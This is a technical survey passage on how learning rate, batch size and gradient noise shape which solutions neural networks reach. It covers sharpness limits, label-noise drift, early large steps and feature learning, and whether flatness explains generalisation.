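To test for escape, Wu and colleagues let full-batch gradient descent almost converge and then switched to mini-batches at the same learning rate. Within ten steps, SGD reached a region of high loss in every small model they examined. In larger classifiers on CIFAR-10, the measured norms stayed below the bound and came closer to it as batches shrank. The bound gives a quantitative form to Keskar and colleagues' proposal that noise drives training out of sharp valleys. However, the theorem applies only near a minimum with zero loss. Cohen and colleagues note that sharpness does not always settle at a fixed value during ordinary SGD training, although large steps and small batches do lower it.

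Because the condition concerns the average loss over many possible runs, a few rare runs can determine whether it holds. Suppose a linear network has target 0 and two equally likely examples. A step on the first multiplies the output by −1.5, and a step on the second multiplies it by 0.5. The full-batch step multiplies the output by −0.5, so gradient descent converges. With a batch of one, a step on each example together shrink the output by a quarter, so a typical run also converges. But the squared factors average 1.25, so the expected loss grows by 25% per step. This growth comes from runs that draw the first example many times in a row.

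Gess and Heydecker (2026), in *Large Spikes in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, prove how such runs change the curvature of a two-layer linear network trained with a batch size of one. In cases like this example, the probability of a spike falls only as a power of its height, so large spikes remain plausible even in very wide networks. If the steep examples are common enough, the loss in a typical run grows instead of shrinking, and a spike is almost certain. A large spike lowers the curvature, which is exponentially unlikely to fall substantially without one. In this model, then, SGD reaches flatter minima mainly through loss spikes, which can occur at curvatures where full-batch training would be stable.

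### What else changes with the limit

Lowering sharpness can worsen other properties of the solution. This can happen in diagonal linear networks, which extend the two-parameter model to many input features. The network's prediction is a weighted sum of the features, where feature i has weight βᵢ = uᵢvᵢ. When the parameters start close to zero and training takes tiny steps, it finds an exact fit with a nearly minimal sum of absolute weights, which favours sparse solutions that use few features.

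Even, Pesme and colleagues (2023), in *(S)GD over Diagonal Linear Networks*, trained such a network on 20 examples with 30 features, only three of which mattered. Larger steps lowered the test loss of SGD but raised that of full-batch gradient descent. Each step shrinks uᵢ² − vᵢ², just as it shrank a² − b² before, and shrinks it more for features with larger gradients, which in effect adds a penalty on those features. In full-batch training, the features with larger gradients tend to be the ones that matter, whereas mini-batch noise spreads the shrinkage more evenly. The effects were strongest just below the learning rate at which training diverges.

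Sanyal, Jacobs and Burkholz (2026), in *Mind the Drift*, constructed a case with one sparse and one dense solution. The sparse solution has a sharpness of at least 6.2, while the dense one's can be as low as 4.4. At η = 0.3 the sharpness limit is 6.7, so both can be stable, and gradient descent ended closer to the sparse one. At η = 0.4 the limit is 5, which rules out the sparse solution, and training put more weight on features outside it.

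Their explanation also includes a second effect of finite steps, which they call drift, that can favour the sparse solution. Drift builds up while gradients keep the same sign but largely cancels once the signs alternate at the edge of stability. Sanyal and colleagues also changed the update rule so that features with large gradients received less of the extra penalty. In a larger problem with 768 features, this recovered the sparse solution much better than gradient descent or SGD, even at a large learning rate.

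A similar trade-off appears in nonlinear networks. In *Conflicting Biases at the Edge of Stability*, Matveev, Fojtik and colleagues (2025) trained networks with the full batch at many learning rates, stopping each run at the same training loss. Below a critical learning rate, the final sharpness and the size of the weights (the sum of their absolute values) barely changed. Above it, sharpness fell roughly in inverse proportion to the learning rate, while the weights grew. The critical rate was about 2 divided by the highest sharpness that training with infinitely small steps would reach. The pattern held for fully connected and convolutional networks, a ResNet and a Vision Transformer. The smallest weights never gave the lowest test error, and in some settings an intermediate learning rate did best. For a diagonal network with one training example, the paper proves that the best solution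 is sometimes neither the one with the smallest weights nor the flattest one.

These results strongly support the first premise of the case for replacement, since step size alone can change which solution training reaches, even at equal training loss. They give more limited support to the second premise. They identify a property, low sharpness, but large steps only cap sharpness and do not minimise it. At η = 0.4, the two-parameter model can settle at (1, 1), where the sharpness is 2, or at a minimum where it is 4.6. Deep networks end near the cap because training keeps raising their sharpness until the step size stops it. Whether low sharpness helps on new data is a separate question. Even if it does, changing the learning rate also alters the size and sparsity of the weights, so a difference in test accuracy cannot be attributed to sharpness alone.

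## How mini-batch noise selects among equally good solutions

The stability conditions exclude minima that are too sharp for the step size and batch size, but many others remain. Gradient noise can affect which of these training reaches in two ways. It can cause diffusion, in which the parameters wander at random and may move from a narrow basin into a wider one. It can also cause drift, a steady movement in one direction, even though the noise averages to zero at every step.

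### Diffusion and the ratio η/B

A common model replaces the steps of SGD with a stochastic differential equation, which adds continuous random motion to gradient flow. One SGD step moves the parameters by −η∇L plus a random part with covariance ηC/B times η, where C(θ) is the covariance of the single-example gradients. Let each step take a time η. Brownian motion W, the standard model of continuous random motion, has a variance of η in every direction after that time. Scaling it to match the random part of the step gives

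dθ = −∇L(θ)dt + √(η/B) C(θ)^½ dW.

The learning rate η and batch size B appear only as the ratio η/B, so doubling both leaves the equation unchanged. This is a common argument for raising the learning rate in proportion to the batch size.

If C were constant and equal in all directions, the parameters would behave like a particle in a fluid whose temperature is proportional to η/B. The particle can leave a basin only if random knocks carry it over the surrounding barrier, which is slow. Li, Wang and Arora (2021), in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*, estimate that jumping between basins takes e^(1/η) steps or more, whereas drift within a basin takes about 1/η² steps. For η = 0.01, these expressions are about 10⁴³ and 10,000. The true times also depend on the loss, but at small learning rates drift acts long before such jumps become likely. The rapid escapes that Wu and colleagues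 observed occurred because those minima were unstable and had no barrier to climb.

Real gradient noise is stronger in some directions than in others. At any point it lies in the space spanned by the N single-example gradients, which usually has far fewer dimensions than the network has parameters. In the two-parameter model, every such gradient is a multiple of (b, a). On the curve ab = 1, this vector is perpendicular to the curve, so the noise causes no random motion along the curve. The noise is also only approximately Gaussian. The approximation relies on averaging many examples or many small steps, and it can miss rare events such as the loss spikes that Gess and Heydecker studied.

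### Drift in the two-parameter model

Suppose that every example has target 1 and that training adds a fresh random error, with mean zero and variance σ², to each target at every step. This is called label noise. Let ε be the average of these errors over a mini-batch, which has variance σ²/B, and let r = ab − 1 − ε. One step of SGD is then

a → a − ηrb

b → b − ηra.

Squaring both and subtracting gives

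a² − b² → (1 − η²r²)(a² − b²).

This is the earlier formula for gradient descent, with the label error included in r. Without label noise, a² − b² stops changing once the model fits every example. With label noise, r² still averages about σ²/B on the curve when η is small, so a² − b² keeps shrinking by a fraction of about η²σ²/B per step. Since ab stays close to 1, training moves towards the flattest minimum, a = b = 1, or its mirror image, a = b = −1.

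An explicit penalty of

ησ²(a² + b²)/(4B)

has the same effect. Gradient flow on the loss plus this penalty shrinks a² − b² at a rate of ησ²/B per unit of time, and each step takes a time η. On the curve, this is also the penalty in the modified loss for mini-batches.

The drift is slow. With η = 0.01, σ = 1 and B = 1, a² − b² halves about every 7,000 steps. Without noise, the distance to the valley floor halves in about 7 steps near (3, 1/3) and 34 steps near (1, 1). Halving the learning rate makes the drift take four times as many steps.

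Wind (2022), in *Implicit bias by large learning rate*, shows a similar gap in a small network trained on 200 examples to predict the square of one of 30 input features. Full-batch gradient descent converged in about 1,000 steps, with a mean squared test error of 0.40. Adding label noise at a learning rate of 0.03 reduced the error to 0.01 but took 100,000 steps. Scaling down the network's outputs by a factor of 100 also reduced the error, to 0.00, without label noise.

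### How noise with zero mean can cause drift

johnswentworth (2021), in *SGD's Bias*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, gives a more general argument for drift. It uses the Fokker–Planck equation, which describes how the probability density p of the parameters changes over time. With D = ηC/(2B), the equation for SGD is

∂p/∂t = ∇·[(∇L + ∇·D)p + D∇p].

The term ∇·D appears next to ∇L, so it acts like a second force that moves probability from noisier regions to less noisy ones. The post compares this to a pollen grain in water of uneven temperature. The grain moves faster where the water is warm, so it leaves warm regions sooner and spends more time in cool ones.

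In the comments, Steven Byrnes doubted that the effect was so general. He noted that air molecules cannot easily escape the gaps in a pile of rocks, yet at the same temperature the air there is no denser than in the rest of the room. He wondered whether it matters if one evaluates the gradient at the start or the end of a random step.

johnswentworth replied with a random walk along a line of states. The walk moves left or right with equal probability but leaves some states faster than others, so in the long run it spends more time in those it leaves slowly. The rock pile is different because molecules enter the gaps no faster than they leave. He added that noise of uneven strength need not move a system on average, and may only make movement towards less noise more likely than not. Byrnes accepted the distinction between the rock pile and a difference in temperature.

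*Shape Matters* (HaoChen, Wei and colleagues, 2020) analyses a random walk whose average and typical outcomes differ. A number v starts at 1, and each step multiplies it by 1 + η or 1 − η with equal probability. The mean stays at 1 because a few runs reach very large values. But one step of each kind multiplies v by 1 − η², so with η = 0.1 a typical run falls to about 0.007 after 1,000 steps.

In the two-parameter model, the drift does not depend on this difference. The factor 1 − η²r² is below one whether the noise is positive or negative, so every run with moderate steps moves towards balance.

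Byrnes asked where to evaluate the gradient, and the choice matters in this model. SGD computes the mini-batch gradient at the start of each step and keeps its direction fixed until the end. If the parameters instead flowed continuously down the mini-batch loss for a time η, a² − b² would not change, however strong the label noise. Splitting each step into n smaller steps on the same mini-batch approximates this flow and divides the drift by about n. Smith and colleagues split steps in this way, and test accuracy fell. Their result is consistent with a benefit from drift, but it does not show that drift was the only cause.

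### From two parameters to a network

In a larger network, label noise keeps the parameters moving randomly around a valley of perfectly fitting solutions. At small learning rates, the variance of this motion settles at about ησ²/(2B) in every steep direction. It does not depend on the curvature, because both the noise and the pull back towards the valley are stronger in steeper directions. As in self-stabilisation, a displacement x in a direction with curvature h adds −½x²∇h to the motion. The sum over all steep directions is a drift along the valley of

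−(ησ²/4B)∇tr H

per unit of time, where tr H is the trace of the Hessian. The loss is flat along the valley, so nothing opposes this drift.

Blanc and colleagues proved a local version for networks with a single output, square loss and bounded derivatives up to third order. SGD with label noise stays near a perfectly fitting solution only if the trace has zero slope along the valley at that point. Otherwise it moves away by a distance of order η^0.4 within η^−1.6 steps. This distance goes to zero with the learning rate, so the theorem establishes the direction of the drift but not its endpoint. They also suggested making the regulariser explicit to speed up this slow phase, much as advocates of replacement propose.

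In *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, Damian, Ma and Lee (2021) follow the drift over longer distances. They assume that the network's outputs vary smoothly with its parameters, that the learning rate stays below the stability limit by a fixed margin, and that the loss is not too flat near its minima. Training must also start near a solution with almost zero loss. They prove that, within a polynomial number of steps, label-noise SGD then comes close to an approximately stationary point of L + λR, where λ = ησ²/B, though that point need not be the flattest minimum.

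The regulariser R depends on the learning rate. Each eigenvalue h of the Hessian contributes

−(1/2η) ln(1 − ηh/2),

which is close to h/4 when ηh is small. At ηh = 1.8 it is about 2.6 times h/4, and it grows without bound as h approaches 2/η. Large steps therefore penalise the steepest directions more than a penalty on the trace would.

Li and colleagues' theorem describes the whole path in the limit of very small learning rates, over about 1/η² steps and for any noise covariance. It assumes that the minima form a smooth surface with the same number of steep directions everywhere, and that gradient flow from nearby points reaches that surface. For label noise, the limit is a deterministic flow along the surface that lowers the trace.

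Li and colleagues also showed that this drift can improve generalisation in a diagonal linear network with d features, of which only κ matter. Starting from almost any point, label-noise SGD needs a number of examples proportional to κ ln d to recover the correct weights, while gradient descent started from very large weights needs a number proportional to d. On this task, the solution with the lowest trace is also the correct sparse one. However, in the diagonal network of Sanyal and colleagues, a limit on the largest eigenvalue excluded the sparse solution, so the two measures of flatness can favour different predictions.

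Damian and colleagues tested label noise on a ResNet-18 that already classified every CIFAR-10 training image correctly. They used two starting points, one with a test accuracy of 76% and another, deliberately made bad, with 48%. Mini-batch noise alone would have left the network where it was. When they trained with labels randomly changed with probability 0.2, the network reached the accuracy of ordinary SGD from a random start when it began at the first point, and came within 1% of it from the second. The trace fell as test accuracy rose. However, changing labels also alters the loss, because the best prediction is no longer fully confident, so drift may not explain the whole gain.

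### Why the shape of the noise matters

The noise in these theorems is strongest in the steepest directions. Li and colleagues found that noise of equal strength in every direction also causes a drift, towards a smaller product of the nonzero eigenvalues, but the parameters keep moving randomly along the surface of minima. This drift occurs even though ∇·D is zero for constant noise, so the term in *SGD's Bias* does not account for every way in which noise can favour flat minima.

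HaoChen and colleagues compared the two kinds of noise by adding them to large-batch training of a VGG19 image classifier on CIFAR-100. Gaussian noise of equal strength in every direction reduced validation error by only about 2 percentage points, even with its variance tuned. Label noise reduced it by about 15 points, matching small-batch training.

They explain the difference with a model that predicts a weighted sum of d features, where each weight is the square of a parameter v. Label noise moves each parameter in proportion to its current size, as in the multiplicative random walk above, so it tends to shrink weights that the data do not support. With strong enough label noise and a learning rate that falls in three stages, SGD recovers a sparse solution even from a very large starting point. Gaussian noise moves small and large parameters equally. When the true weights are all zero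 and there are at most a third as many examples as features, training with small steps and Gaussian noise has no stable long-run distribution. The zero solution is the flattest, but slightly sharper wrong solutions occupy a much larger volume, which outweighs its flatness.

The shape of ordinary mini-batch noise can also change as the parameters move. Damian and colleagues built a six-parameter model that cannot fit all 13 of its examples at once. In simulations, two of the parameters kept circling a ring, because the noise at each position pushed them on to the next. No fixed penalty can reproduce this, because it would have to decrease all the way round the ring and yet return to its starting value. The fourth premise of the case for replacement therefore fails for this example.

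### When less noise means a sharper solution

The theorems that link label noise to flatness apply to networks with one output. *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (Xu, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) studies networks with several outputs, whose labels can have different amounts of noise. The networks are deep and linear, which means they multiply their input by a series of weight matrices. The paper assumes that SGD minimises the modified loss for mini-batches, in the limit of a small learning rate, rather than following the training path. Under this assumption, SGD selects the perfect fit with the smallest gradient fluctuation, which is the average squared length of the mini-batch gradient.

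For a single example with square loss, this fluctuation is a sum over the outputs. Each term is the squared length of that output's gradient, multiplied by the variance of its label noise. The trace of the Hessian is the same sum without the noise variances, so minimising one minimises the other if all outputs have equal and independent noise. Xu and colleagues prove that in their model SGD selects the flattest solution, the one with the smallest trace, only in this case. Otherwise the trace grows at least as fast as the square root of the ratio of the largest noise variance to the smallest, so it can become arbitrarily large.

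In a two-layer network that should copy two independent inputs to two outputs, the flattest perfect fit has a Hessian trace of 8. If the label noise has a standard deviation of 1 on one output and 0.1 on the other, their formula gives a trace of 18.7 for the solution with the smallest fluctuation. Reducing the 0.1 to 0.01 raises that trace to about 146.

The difference arises because the two outputs share a hidden layer. A first-layer weight scales the noise that reaches the second layer's gradients from both outputs, whereas a second-layer weight passes back only the noise of its own output. For the output with little noise, a large second-layer weight therefore adds little fluctuation and allows the first-layer weight to be small. In the first example, the second-layer weight is about 2.7 and the first-layer weight about 0.38, while in the flattest solution both are 1. Two separate copies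 of the two-parameter model, which share no weights, would each still move to their flattest point.

Xu and colleagues then tested the prediction on small nonlinear networks, namely fully connected ReLU networks, a recurrent network and a transformer with one attention layer. They trained most of these to match the outputs of a larger network with random weights, and one to classify MNIST digits. Unequal label noise led to a larger trace than equal noise in every architecture, with both square loss and cross-entropy. The trace rose as the noise became more unequal and then levelled off, and they attribute the levelling off to the limited length of the runs. In the linear network, switching to full-batch gradient descent during training stopped the rise in sharpness, so mini-batch noise caused the rise there.

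The noise in these tests was artificial and often extreme. In the transformer, for example, the noise had a standard deviation of 4 on one output and 0.04 on the others. The runs with equal noise also had more noise in total. In the theory, total noise affects only the speed of the drift, but in a run of limited length it could also affect the final sharpness. Xu and colleagues suggest that language data may contain a natural imbalance, because common words such as "the" are much easier to predict than nouns and verbs, but they did not test this on text. Their theory also leaves out the edge of stability, and they note that very large learning rates might suppress the sharpening.

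These results weaken the second premise in its usual form. In this model, SGD favours solutions with low gradient fluctuation, and these are flat only when the noise has the right structure. A sharpness penalty would then move training away from the solution that SGD selects, whereas a penalty on the squared length of mini-batch gradients would lead to the same solution as SGD at small learning rates.

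## What large early steps change in the features a network learns

The explanations so far attribute generalisation to a property of the point where training ends, such as low sharpness or small gradient fluctuations. A looser claim is that large steps early in training help a network explore. On this view, the path matters more than the final curvature because it determines which features the network learns, meaning the patterns in the input that it relies on. Most training schedules lower the learning rate towards the end, so large early steps can help only if their effect lasts through the small steps that follow.

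### The order in which a network learns patterns

Li, Wei and Ma (2019), in *Towards Explaining the Regularization Effect of Initial Large Learning Rate*, compared Wide ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 with initial learning rates of 0.1 and 0.01. The network with the smaller rate performed better on both training and validation images until epoch 60, when both rates fell to a fifth of their value. The network with the larger initial rate then overtook it, reaching a final validation accuracy of 90.41%, compared with 84.93% for the other.

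To explain this, they constructed data with two kinds of pattern. The first is noisy, and a straight boundary separates its classes, but finding that boundary takes many examples because the data have so many dimensions. The second consists of three nearly identical directions, with the middle one in one class and the outer two in the other. No straight boundary separates these, but a network can memorise them from few examples. In a simplified version, a fifth of the examples contain only the noisy pattern, a fifth contain only the memorisable one, and the rest contain both.

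At a small learning rate, the network memorises the three directions first. It then classifies every example containing them correctly, so those examples produce almost no gradient, and the network has only the remaining fifth of the data from which to learn the noisy pattern. At a large rate, noise keeps switching the ReLU units on and off, so the network cannot maintain the precise arrangement it needs to tell the three directions apart. It therefore learns the noisy pattern first, from four fifths of the data, and memorises the three directions after the rate falls.

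Let p be the share of examples with only the noisy pattern, and let κ² be the number of dimensions divided by the number of examples. Li, Wei and Ma prove that the network trained with a small learning rate has a test error of at least order p, while the network that starts with a large rate has a test error of at most order pκ, up to a logarithmic factor. This holds even when the small-rate network reaches the lower training loss. The proof uses Gaussian noise of equal strength in every direction rather than real mini-batch noise.

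They then created a similar conflict in CIFAR-10 by adding a 7 × 7 pixel patch that encodes the class to 40,000 training images and leaving the other 10,000 clean. For the patched images, the network saw only the patch a fifth of the time. The table gives accuracy on clean validation images.

| Training data | Large rate, then small | Small rate throughout |
|---|---|---|
| With patches | 87.61% | 69.89% |
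| 50,000 clean images | 90% | 83% |
| 10,000 clean images | 76% | 65% |

The small-rate network was only slightly more accurate than if it had trained on the clean images alone, while the patches barely reduced the large-rate network's accuracy. A third network, trained at a small rate throughout but with random noise added before each activation, reached 81.36%. The researchers reduced this noise to almost nothing after epoch 30. On ordinary CIFAR-10, similar noise raised small-rate accuracy from 84.93% to 89.65% in a single run. Explicit noise can therefore replace much of the large rate's effect, but it disturbs the early path of training and adds no term to the loss. It is not obvious that a fixed penalty that only ranks final solutions would have the same effect.

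### Sparse features while the loss stands still

In many runs with a large learning rate, the training loss soon levels off and falls again only when the learning rate drops. Andriushchenko, Varre and colleagues (2022) found in *SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features* that networks generalise better the longer this plateau lasts.

Their explanation builds on label noise. With square loss, an SGD step is identical to a full-batch step with random noise added to the labels, and the variance of that noise is proportional to the training loss. If large steps keep the loss high, the noise persists, and ordinary SGD behaves like label-noise SGD. They conjecture that this noise shrinks the gradients of the network's outputs, which in a ReLU network means each unit responds to as few examples as possible.

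In DenseNet image classifiers trained without any penalty, the share of units near the output that were active for a typical input was usually 50–60% after training with small steps and 10–20% with larger ones. These figures count highly correlated units as one. On CIFAR-100, test error was about 60% with small steps and 35% with large ones.

A smaller experiment gives more evidence about the cause. A network with ten units in each hidden layer learned to imitate one with two units per layer from 50 examples. Every run reached a training loss of 0.001, but those that spent longer at the large learning rate had sparser features and a lower test loss. Large steps alone were not enough to find the sparsest solution in a diagonal linear network trained with full-batch gradient descent. Andriushchenko and colleagues leave open whether sparsity causes better generalisation on natural images.

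### How large the first rate should be

Most advice on initial learning rates gives only a wide range in which training neither converges nor diverges. Sadrtdinov, Kodryan and colleagues (2024) found in *Where Do Large Learning Rates Lead Us?* that only the lowest rates in this range work reliably with a single drop in the rate. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at one constant rate, then either continued at a small rate or averaged the weights of successive checkpoints. They held the length of the weight vector fixed because, with normalisation layers, the effective step size otherwise changes as the weights grow or shrink.

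Networks started at learning rates below the convergence threshold fit the training set but generalised worse, and neither averaging nor a smaller rate afterwards helped. When training started just above the threshold, every small rate tried next led to equally good solutions. These solutions lay close together, and the error stayed low on the straight line between them. Higher starting rates gave worse solutions that differed more from one another.

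In an artificial task with 16 features, each sufficient to identify the class, networks trained below the threshold relied a little on every feature and generalised poorly. Networks trained just above it specialised in a few features, and those trained at still higher rates learned less from any of them. Sparsity therefore peaked near the best learning rate and did not rise steadily with step size. On CIFAR-10, the best networks relied mainly on medium-scale detail. Sadrtdinov and colleagues contrast this with the idea that large rates favour the features that are easiest to fit. They suggest that a network may rely on more complex features if those predict the class better.

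In a conventional set-up with momentum, weight decay and augmented images, the best initial learning rates were again just above the threshold and gave about 95% test accuracy. Starting too high did less damage when the rate fell gradually through the useful range. Practical schedules usually lower the rate this way, so engineers rarely need to find the threshold exactly.

### Shortcuts in the training data

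If large steps change which features a network uses, the effect should be clearest where an easily learned feature is misleading. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues tested this in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025), using datasets with a built-in shortcut. In Colored MNIST, for example, a digit's colour matches its class in 97.5% of training images but is uninformative in the test set. They trained most networks at a constant learning rate until the networks classified every training image correctly.

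Across the learning rates tested, a ResNet-18's accuracy on Colored MNIST ranged from 68.3% to 91.5%, and larger rates gave higher accuracy. A ResNet-50's accuracy ranged from 42.0% to 95.7% on Double MNIST, where a second, brighter digit is the shortcut. The effect was small for simpler networks. A fully connected network's accuracy on Colored MNIST varied by about 3 percentage points. For a pretrained transformer on CelebA, a dataset of face photographs, accuracy on the group with the lowest accuracy ranged from 40.9% to 48.2%.

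Larger learning rates also made networks easier to compress. To score compressibility, the researchers removed between 10% and 90% of a network's units and averaged the fraction of test accuracy that remained. The table shows the best accuracy a ResNet-18 reached when they varied one setting at a time, with the best compressibility score in brackets. The best accuracy and the best score may come from different runs. In MNIST-CIFAR, the shortcut is a digit shown with the object. The L1 penalty is proportional to the sum of the absolute weights, and the L2 penalty to the sum of the squared weights. ASAM is a variant of sharpness-aware minimisation, which lowers the loss at nearby weights chosen to make the loss high.

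| Setting varied | Colored MNIST | MNIST-CIFAR | Double MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 92.2% (0.80) | 47.5% (0.69) | 96.4% (0.80) |
| Batch size | 90.3% (0.66) | 46.2% (0.53) | 96.6% (0.51) |
| L1 penalty | 90.3% (0.86) | 46.1% (0.85) | 95.9% (0.93) |
| L2 penalty | 89.7% (0.76) | 47.1% (0.62) | 97.1% (0.73) |
| ASAM | 91.0% (0.52) | 34.1% (0.77) | 95.8% (0.63) |
| Large rate with L2 penalty | 94.3% (0.87) | 48.3% (0.73) | 97.8% (0.89) |

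Ordinary weight penalties came within three points of the accuracy reached with a large learning rate, and the L1 penalty produced the most compressible networks on two of the three datasets. These results support explicit penalties more than the paper's title suggests, although combining a penalty with a large learning rate gave the highest accuracy throughout. ASAM's poor result on MNIST-CIFAR suggests that seeking flatness does not always remove a shortcut.

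Barsbey and colleagues propose a different mechanism from the learning order described by Li, Wei and Ma. Networks learn the shortcut early at any learning rate, but large steps make their outputs grow quickly, so they become confidently wrong on the few images that contradict it. Suppose 2.5% of images contradict the shortcut and the network favours the shortcut's answer by a margin m. With cross-entropy, an image that fits the shortcut has a loss of ln(1 + e^(−m)), and one that contradicts it has a loss m higher. The contradicting images make up 30% of the total loss at m = 2 and 98% at m = 6. The network then has to correct its answers on these images, and large steps can eliminate the units that rely on the shortcut. These images' peak share of the loss during training correlated strongly with test accuracy, though this does not prove that they caused the gain.

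Two other results are relevant to the exploration claim. On CIFAR-10, training at a learning rate of 0.1 for the first 1,000 steps, or about two passes through the data, and then at 0.001 kept almost all the benefit of the higher rate. Accuracy and compressibility began to improve at rates too low to make the network's activity sparser, which suggests that sparse activity is a by-product of large steps rather than the reason they help.

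### Memorisation in diffusion models

Diffusion models generate images by removing noise step by step. A network learns to do this from known examples with noise added, but one that did it perfectly on a finite training set would only reproduce its training examples. Suppose the data are two numbers, −1 and 1, and the noise has standard deviation σ. The best guess of the original, given a noisy value y, is tanh(y/σ²). Its slope at zero is 1/σ², or 100 for σ = 0.1, so the guess switches abruptly from one memorised example to the other as y crosses zero.

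A network needs high sharpness to represent such an abrupt function, and large steps make sharp minima unstable. In *Taking a Big Step*, Wu, Marion and colleagues (2025) proved this for two-layer networks and one-dimensional data. When σ is small and the learning rate is at least of order σ², SGD cannot settle stably at a minimum arbitrarily close to the memorising solution. The argument also covers gradient descent on the exact expected loss, so the effect comes from the step size rather than gradient noise. Their experiments suggest that it extends beyond one dimension.

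This benefit comes from failing to minimise the training objective, so better optimisation cannot explain it. However, large steps may not be the main reason that practical models memorise little. *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (2026) lists two other explanations. With large datasets, memorisation may take so long that training stops first, and the training objective may favour the overall structure of the data over individual examples.

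### The river valley

Wen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates*, offer a rival explanation of the familiar training curve, in which large steps simply optimise better. They picture the loss as a valley with steep sides and a river that descends gently along its floor. A simple example is

L(x, y) = 50x² − y,

where x runs across the valley and y along the river. Each step of gradient descent moves y forward by η. After 1,000 steps, a learning rate of 0.01 has lowered the river part of the loss by 10, and a rate of 0.001 by only 1. Gradient noise meanwhile keeps the parameters some way up the valley's sides, which adds a loss roughly proportional to η. The faster run can therefore look worse until its rate falls and it drops to the river.

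They tested the picture on GPT-2, a small language model. After training it on 20 billion tokens (words or parts of words), they continued for another 5 billion, with the learning rate either held constant or gradually lowered. Along the straight line between the model's weights before and after those 5 billion tokens, the loss formed a valley when the rate was constant and fell smoothly when it was lowered.

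Wen and colleagues attribute the valley to differences in how predictable text is. In their model, a network predicts a resident's name from a city, and the trace of the Hessian for each city is one minus the sum of the squared name probabilities. The trace is about 0.02 if 99% of residents share one name and the rest share another, but 0.9 if ten names are equally common. Predictable facts therefore lie along the river and uncertain ones on the steep sides. When they trained GPT-2 on such data, a falling learning rate helped most for cities with varied names, while a constant rate did slightly better on the predictable ones. In this account, too, large steps change what a network learns first, but the change is attributed to speed.

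### Experiments that can separate the two explanations

Once a network fits its training data almost perfectly, moving between solutions that fit equally well cannot lower the training loss. If the early learning rate still affects performance on new data, it does so by influencing which of these solutions the network reaches. The imitation experiment of Andriushchenko and colleagues isolates this effect by comparing networks with equal training losses. Barsbey and colleagues come close, since the pattern persisted when they trained until the cross-entropy was below 0.00001. The patched images show which pattern the network used as well as how accurate it was.

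Even these experiments do not rule out that small learning rates are only slower. Sadrtdinov and colleagues say only that small rates cannot reach the best solutions in any reasonable training time. If label-noise drift is responsible, a small rate might reach them eventually.

Comparing losses cannot distinguish the two explanations when a language model sees each text only once, because the training loss then already estimates the loss on new text. The valley shape between GPT-2 checkpoints also fits both explanations, since a network that bounces between the valley's sides could be learning sparser features or moving along the valley floor towards lower loss.

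Matching test errors do not show that networks have learned the same thing either. In *Same Error, Different Function*, Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues (2026) trained networks to forecast stock volatility with three optimisers, using the same starting weights and data order. Predictions differed between optimisers by 5% to 17% of the typical forecast error, but error sizes differed by less than 0.7% of it. They tuned the learning rate separately for each optimiser, so the result does not isolate the effect of step size. However, a similar comparison of learning rates could miss a change in features if it reported only the error.

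## Whether flatness, or the optimiser at all, explains generalisation

The third premise in the case for replacement is that networks generalise because their solutions have a property that large learning rates and gradient noise encourage, which most accounts take to be flatness. Flatness may not be the cause, and some researchers doubt that the optimiser's bias towards certain solutions matters much, because most weight settings that fit the data might generalise anyway.

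### Why flatness might help, and the rescaling objection

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber argued that flat minima take fewer digits to describe. Another argument is that flat minima are more robust to the difference between the training loss and the loss on new data. This difference shifts each minimum slightly. If every minimum shifts by the same distance, the loss at the trained weights rises more at a sharp minimum than at a flat one.

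The two-parameter model illustrates a problem with both arguments. The points (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both satisfy ab = 1, so they give the same prediction for every input, but their sharpness is 2 and about 100. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) showed that the same rescaling is possible in networks with ReLU units. Multiplying one layer's weights by a positive number and dividing the next layer's by the same number leaves every output unchanged, but can make the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, and therefore its trace, arbitrarily large. Every such network that generalises well therefore has a far sharper equivalent that makes the same predictions.

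Other definitions of flatness fail too. Keskar and colleagues looked for the highest loss in a small region around the solution. If one layer's weights shrink enough, that region includes the point where they are all zero and the output is constant. Dinh and colleagues also proved that another measure, the volume of the connected region with low loss, is infinite at every minimum they considered. In the two-parameter model, the loss is below 0.005 wherever ab lies between 0.9 and 1.1. This band is 0.2/a high, so its area between a = 1 and a = A is 0.2 ln A, which grows without limit as A increases.

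The same model shows where the arguments for flatness go wrong. At (1, 1), either parameter can change by 0.1 before the loss reaches about 0.005. At (10, 0.1), a can change by 1 but b by only 0.01. The sharp solution needs one more decimal place for b and one fewer for a, so it doesn't take longer to describe. Now suppose that new data require ab = 1.1. The loss rises to 0.005 at both points, because the valley moves by about 0.07 at the flat point and only 0.01 at the sharp one. The robustness argument fails because it requires the valley to move equally far at both.

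The objection proves that good sharp solutions exist, but not that training reaches them. At a learning rate of 0.4, the sharpness limit of 5 rules out (10, 0.1). Flatness could still be informative about the solutions that training finds. Flatness can also be defined so that rescaling does not change it, which is the aim of *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019). One simple way is to multiply each parameter's curvature by the square of its value and add the results. In the two-parameter model this gives a²b² + b²a², which is 2 everywhere on the curve ab = 1.

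This correction weakens the support for the third premise. Label noise moves the model from (10, 0.1) towards (1, 1), but the corrected measure stays at 2 throughout. The stability limit and the drift both act on ordinary sharpness, so evidence that they lower it doesn't show that they lower a version that could affect predictions.

### Correlations between sharpness and test performance

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, tested more than 40 possible predictors of generalisation. Their main experiment used 2,187 convolutional networks for CIFAR-10, with three options for each of seven settings, including learning rate, batch size, depth and dropout, which switches off random units during training. They stopped training each network at nearly the same loss and ranked the networks by the gap between test and training error.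 The table shows how closely some predictors matched this ranking when only one setting changed, and across all the networks. A score of 1 means the same order, −1 the reverse order and 0 no relationship.

| Predictor | Learning rate | Batch size | Dropout | All networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case sharpness | 0.72 | 0.54 | −0.36 | 0.40 |
| Same, adjusted for weight size | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.15 | 0.48 |
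| Distance from starting weights | −0.72 | −0.32 | −0.83 | −0.26 |
| The setting itself | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.97 | – |

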